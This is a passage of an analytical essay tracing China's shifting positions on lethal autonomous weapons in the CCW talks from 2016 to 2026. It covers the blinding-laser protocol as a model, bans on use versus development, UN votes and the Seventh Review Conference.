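China was the first permanent member of the Security Council to conclude that existing law was insufficient, but other governments had already done so. According to *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Human Rights Watch's survey of 97 countries' positions, Chile argued this in April 2016 and cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, eight months before China did both. Some states also shared China's doubts about reviews. Roele notes that the chair's report on the April meeting recorded their belief that existing reviews were inadequate for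 LAWS.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position. Article 36's briefing records that, before the April meeting, the ICRC said states could not leave the "fundamental questions" about the human role "solely" to national reviews and should agree on limits to autonomy. In its opening statement to the December conference, the ICRC (2016) asked the parties to review whether the CCW's protections were still adequate in light of new technologies, and to continue the work on autonomous weapons in a GGE. It did not conclude in that statement that the law was insufficient, or call for a new treaty on LAWS.

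### The same dispute ten years later

By November 2026 the Red Cross had taken a firmer position. It held that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed negotiations on a binding agreement, arguing that existing law was enough. Most of the CCW's 128 parties disagreed. In August 2026 the campaign coalition, under its newer name Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted 130 countries worldwide in favour of a binding instrument.

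The American case had also become more ambitious. In a working paper of 4 November, quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the United States denied that anyone had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or to require new prohibitions. It argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the risk to civilians. It preferred non-binding rules because states can update them quickly and because a treaty would create separate legal regimes for states that did and did not ratify it. The argument about civilian risk seriously challenges China's premise about distinction, since better guidance can plainly make a weapon more accurate. But the accuracy of a missile that steers itself towards a target a person chose is poor evidence of how well a weapon would choose its own targets among people.

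Russia's reasoning in 2026 combined arguments from both sides of the 2016 debate. Oleg Postnikov, a Russian foreign ministry official, called existing humanitarian law robust enough, as Britain had, and wanted agreed definitions before any treaty, as China had (Kitson, 2026, *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons*). Britain had moved a little. In 2024 it told the UN that humanitarian law and the existing regulatory framework were suitable, but by November 2026 it was proposing negotiations with France and Germany on an instrument that might or might not be binding.

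The question of whether the problem was breaches of existing law or a gap in it also came up in the drafting. Løvold recounts that delegates at the November conference drafted a sentence saying that a new instrument would primarily "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Governments that thought the law was complete could accept the emphasis on existing law, while those that saw a gap could rely on the provision for new rules.

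### Easier wars and indiscriminate harm

China began its third point by describing LAWS as "especially suited" to dangerous missions under nuclear, biological or chemical threat, where using a machine avoids risking a soldier's life. But a remotely controlled vehicle offers the same protection, so autonomy helps mainly when radio links fail or the operator cannot react in time. A machine that measures radiation also does not need to be lethal. China did not describe a mission that would require a weapon to attack on its own.

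China then warned that the development and use of LAWS would "lower the threshold and cost of war", making wars easier to start and more frequent. It presumably reasoned that leaders will hesitate less to fight if they can send machines instead of risking the deaths of many of their own soldiers. Brazil had raised a similar concern at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, when it spoke of a lower human cost leading to "the trivialization of war".

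The argument that LAWS could lower the threshold for war is separate from the one about a legal gap. Humanitarian law applies equally to attacker and defender. The UN Charter governs the decision to go to war and forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. An army could obey every rule on distinction and proportionality while its government found war easier to begin. A protocol on the use of LAWS, which is all that China supported, would therefore do little about the threshold. Limits on developing or possessing the weapons would address it more directly.

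China's prediction that LAWS "will" lower the threshold for war is also more confident than its argument allows. Cruise missiles and piloted drones already let governments attack without risking their own troops, so LAWS would extend an existing trend. Cheap machines could also help a weak state deter a stronger neighbour. In its 2022 working paper, China wanted military AI to reduce combatant casualties, one of the effects behind its 2016 argument, as well as to protect civilians and prevent unintended escalation.

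China also made a stronger claim about distinction in the third point than in the second. It had called the ability of LAWS to distinguish "doubtful", but now wrote that they "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians" and can easily cause indiscriminate killing. "Effectively" may mean that the machines can distinguish to some extent but not reliably, or the wording may be careless. Asking states to "exercise caution", as China did, makes sense if the ability is doubtful, but it is too little if LAWS cannot distinguish, because the law already forbids using them where civilians are at risk. China also asked states to prevent "indiscriminate use against civilians", which was already illegal.

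### What China said about the law afterwards

China soon stopped emphasising the gap in existing law. Kania noted in Lawfare that its April 2018 position paper no longer included support for a binding protocol and instead stressed "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, China told the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 that countries should comply with humanitarian law and observe ethical norms when developing AI weapons, and its arms control envoy called for international rules on military AI. This is compatible with a gap in existing law, since a government can want countries to comply with that law while also wanting some new rules.

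The 2022 paper departed further from the 2016 argument. China now held that the weapons it called acceptable could comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution, although in 2016 it had said LAWS could not make proportionate decisions. The two statements are consistent if "LAWS" in 2016 meant only weapons without human control, but China had not defined the term. It still wanted a ban on the weapons it considered unacceptable, so it had not given up on new law altogether.

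In 2016, China criticized weapons reviews because they varied from state to state, but the measures for acceptable weapons that it left to each country in 2022 could vary in the same way. The 2022 paper does not mention weapons reviews, and neither does the working paper China submitted in November 2025. In the later paper, China wrote that military AI should comply with humanitarian law and encouraged states to strengthen their "national responsibilities".

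Mako, in the Lieber Institute article, criticises China for offering "precious little visibility" into how it reviews new weapons, which it must do as a party to Additional Protocol I. Outsiders must therefore rely largely on China's own assessment of whether its weapons are lawful. Mako adds that other major powers are similarly secretive, and the treaty does not require any of them to publish. China could nevertheless describe its procedure without revealing a weapon's capabilities, as six states had done in outline by April 2016. Its silence is awkward because it wrote in 2016 that such reviews could not address the concerns about LAWS.

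## The binding protocol China supported, and what became of it

To fill the gap it saw in existing law, China supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", similar to Protocol IV, which bans blinding laser weapons. China did not explicitly call for a ban, and "issues related to the use" could mean either a prohibition or restrictions, such as limits on where an army may send the weapons. Only the comparison with Protocol IV suggests that China had a prohibition in mind. China also asked states to exercise caution until they found "an appropriate solution", but this request would not have been legally binding.

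### The blinding-laser model

The CCW parties adopted Protocol IV in October 1995, and it took effect in 1998. Its rules fit into four short articles:

- Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary corrective lenses. Blinding need only be one of the weapon's combat functions. Parties also may not transfer such weapons to any state or non-state group.
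- Article 2 obliges parties to take all feasible precautions, including training their troops, to avoid blinding people with other lasers.
- Article 3 exempts blindness that occurs as a side effect of legitimate military uses, such as aiming a laser at a tank's optical equipment.
- Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, which means visual acuity below 20/200 with both eyes open. At 20/200, a person must stand 20 feet from an object to see what someone with normal sight sees from 200.

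None of the protocol's articles restricts the development, production or stockpiling of blinding lasers, so a party can make and keep any number of them as long as it never uses or sells one.

Protocol IV was an attractive model because of its timing. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes it as an example of states banning a weapon before anyone used it, and counts 111 parties as of May 2026. China joined the protocol even though Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was advertising the ZM-87, a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, in 1995. In 2016 LAWS seemed to be at a similar or earlier stage, since most states denied that they existed. This part of the comparison is weaker now. Mako wrote in the Lieber Institute article in March 2026 that armies had used AI-enabled drones with significant autonomous functions in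 recent conflicts.

Protocol IV is also narrow in scope. Armies gave up little under the ban because they kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, which can damage eyes but have other purposes. A similarly narrow protocol on LAWS would have suited a government that wanted to exclude defensive and non-lethal uses.

The comparison is much weaker on definition. A doctor can measure whether a victim's sight has fallen below 20/200, but can't tell from a body whether a person or a program chose the target. Investigators would need the weapon's software or logs, which the army that fired it would be very unlikely to hand over. The negotiators of 1995 could also borrow a threshold that eye doctors already used, while no such threshold exists for autonomy.

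The design test would transfer a little better to autonomous weapons. A drone might have a switch between a manual mode and a mode in which it picks its own targets. A ban worded like Article 1 would cover that drone, because the second mode is one of its combat functions. But an army could buy the drone with only the manual mode and add the other by a software update in wartime, while a laser's purpose is harder to change quickly.

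Article 3's exemption would also cause problems if copied into a ban on LAWS. It might cover a piloted drone that finishes its attack on its own after jamming cuts the radio link. An army that expects constant jamming could then rely on the exemption for most of its attacks. This also suggests why a ban on LAWS would restrict armies more than a ban on blinding lasers. Soldiers have many other ways to disable an enemy, but a drone that depends on a radio link may be useless when that link is jammed.

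### Banning use but not development

A ban on use alone has some practical advantages. Other states can sometimes observe how an army uses a weapon, but much of the development of LAWS is writing software that resembles civilian software. Armies may also need to build autonomous drones to test their defences against them.

The disadvantage of banning only use is that a state that has built and stored the weapons can break the ban quickly, and its rivals know this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of poison gas in war, but many states reserved the right to retaliate with it, and the major powers built up large stocks. States did not ban the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

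The 2016 paper mentions only the use of LAWS, not their transfer. If China's protocol had copied Article 1 in full, it would also have banned exports, a real concession for a country that sells armed drones widely.

China was more explicit in April 2018 about limiting the ban to use. Its written paper for that month's GGE session had dropped the call for a protocol, but on 13 April, the last day of the session, its delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Kania quoted these words in Lawfare a few days later. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the delegation stressed that the ban would cover use only. The Campaign added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, noting that the call did not extend to development or production.

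Many readers therefore took the statement as a call for a ban with a large loophole. Protocol IV has the same loophole, and the 2016 paper also addressed only use. The 2018 statement added the word "ban", which made China's position firmer about the kind of rule it wanted, and "fully autonomous", which narrowed the range of weapons the rule would cover.

### From support to conditions

China's next major document, a position paper on regulating all military uses of AI, hardly took the idea further. China submitted it to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. In *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, Zhao (2021) reported for China Daily that the paper covered research, development, deployment and use, and aimed, among other things, to prevent an arms race. Zhao quoted a foreign ministry spokesman calling for an international system with universal participation, but reported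 no proposal for a protocol on LAWS.

In a working paper submitted to the GGE in 2022, China again pointed to the protocol on blinding lasers, writing that states "could consider following the example" of Protocol IV and work towards a legal instrument prohibiting weapons with all five of the traits on its list. Unlike its 2018 statement, this covered the weapons themselves, not just their use, and so might extend to building them. But in 2018 China had wanted to conclude a protocol, and now it only suggested that states consider one. It also proposed that they consider drawing up ethical norms "as a priority". China left the weapons it found acceptable to national regulation, but asked for "self-restraint" in their research and development, human-machine interaction throughout their life cycle, and training for the people who develop and use them.

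By 2024 China had added a condition. Mako quotes a statement from that year in which it backed a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe". China repeated the condition in October 2025, along with its call for prior consensus on characterisation and scope, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). The statement was made to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The call for consensus was close to the first point of the 2016 paper, which asked for a definition, but that paper supported a protocol in a separate point and did not explicitly make China's support depend on agreement about the definition.

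China left the treaty out of other recent documents. In the paper it submitted to the CCW parties' meeting the next month, China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and hoped for substantive progress "as soon as possible", but did not mention a binding instrument. It also left one out of its April 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which proposed human control over weapons, national laws suited to each country and a promise by the major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI.

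In late November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. In it, the government complained of "the absence of international rules" for emerging technologies and warned that the militarisation of these fields was accelerating. It also described China's general approach to arms control as "step-by-step" and "acceptable to all parties". A government could sincerely hold both views, but in the CCW this approach can prolong the absence of rules.

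The tone in 2026 was similar. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). In the First Committee's general debate on 8 October, Sun Xiaobo, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China wanted humans to bear final responsibility and weapons to remain under human control, and that it opposed an AI arms race and governance by exclusive alliances. The account by the state news agency Xinhua, republished in 中国宁波网's *中国代表：日本已成为威胁地区和平稳定的突出因素*, does not mention a treaty on LAWS.

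### Two abstentions

On 6 November 2025 the First Committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, L.41, with 156 votes in favour. Mako writes that the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. The abstention is puzzling because the resolution's main request was close to China's own position. As quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), it called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument in the GGE "with a view to future negotiation". This kept the subject in China's preferred forum and did not demand immediate talks. China may have objected to another passage, or it may not have wanted the General Assembly, which decides by majority, to direct a body that works by consensus.

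The committee made a stronger request on 29 October 2026, when it called on the CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. 日本時事新聞 reports that China abstained again. The campaign's headline, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, confirms the number in favour but not how China voted.

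China's condition had been partly met by then. The GGE had adopted its final report by consensus in September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026) of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a text defining LAWS, agreed by nearly 130 countries. This provided a characterisation, but there was less agreement on scope. A Red Cross working paper cited by the Japanese report noted that the GGE had restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on which weapons to prohibit or restrict. China could therefore still argue in October that one of its two requirements was missing.

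### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 under Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland. The parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. The United States proposed a non-binding text on LAWS, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

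日本時事新聞 reports the details of the compromise from the final document. The GGE will meet for ten days a year and submit a report in 2028. Its task is to write an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument will specify how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should carry it out. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements for such an instrument. The 2028 report must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The parties thus postponed for two years the decision on a binding protocol, which China had supported in 2016.

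The published reports include no statement by China's delegation at the conference, and the final document does not name any states that objected. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the softening of the text to Russia and adds that activists criticised Russia and the United States in particular. China may have supported negotiations, opposed them quietly or said little.

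### Why China took this position

The most favourable explanation is that China has humanitarian concerns and wants rules that the other military powers will also obey. It had spoken of banning "evil weapons" since 2015, and it accepted Protocol IV when one of its own companies had a blinding laser to sell. In 2024 it joined the Red Cross, France and other countries in launching an initiative to strengthen respect for humanitarian law. According to Mako, China favours the GGE because the major powers take part in it. This preference is consistent with China's decision to stay out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. A treaty on LAWS without the United States and Russia would restrict China but not its main military competitor. But the CCW also gives China a veto, so a government that wanted no treaty at all could express the same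 preference.

Kania read the position as deliberately ambiguous. Calling for a ban earned China credit, while the narrow definition and the exclusion of development left its military free to continue development. Kania pointed out that the Chinese air force announced a contest for autonomous drone swarms at about the time of the April 2018 statement. The frequent changes in wording show that the position was ambiguous, but it is harder to establish that this was deliberate, since diplomats who wanted a ban and officers who wanted the weapons could have produced the same record without coordinating.

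Mako calls China's stance "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk" because the proposed ban is so narrow, and he expects Chinese delegates to keep protecting room for the military's AI ambitions. The risk is lower still as long as Russia and the United States refuse to negotiate, because China can support a treaty in principle without having to sign one, and others take the blame. The campaign's director, quoted by Edwards, named the United States, Israel and Russia among about a dozen opponents of a binding instrument, but not China.

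China's conduct in the final year of the GGE's mandate fits this account. China was not among the 26 countries that Automated Decision Research listed as speaking at least five times at the March 2026 session. Xinhua, meanwhile, publicised what the Americans and Russians had done in September. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed a Washington Post report that the two countries had each brought around ten lawyers to a closed meeting and removed several safeguards, including human review of targets identified by an AI system. 谭 did not report whether China's diplomats had tried to keep the safeguards. China's quietness is weak evidence of motive, however, because its delegation may have been content with the text.

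The three explanations overlap, and a government can worry about a weapon while building it, but future evidence could help separate them. China could state what would make conditions "mature". If other states met that requirement and China then added a new one instead of negotiating, that would favour Kania's reading. If China accepted a ban on weapons with only some of the five traits, including weapons its own forces want, that would be hard to explain as a gesture that gave up little. The same would be true if it published rules limiting its own military's use of LAWS, especially if it adopted them before any treaty required it.

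The GGE's recommendation in 2028 may be the clearest test of whether China would agree to a binding protocol, but only if Russia and the United States stop objecting to one. If either blocks it again, China will not have to reveal whether it would have agreed.
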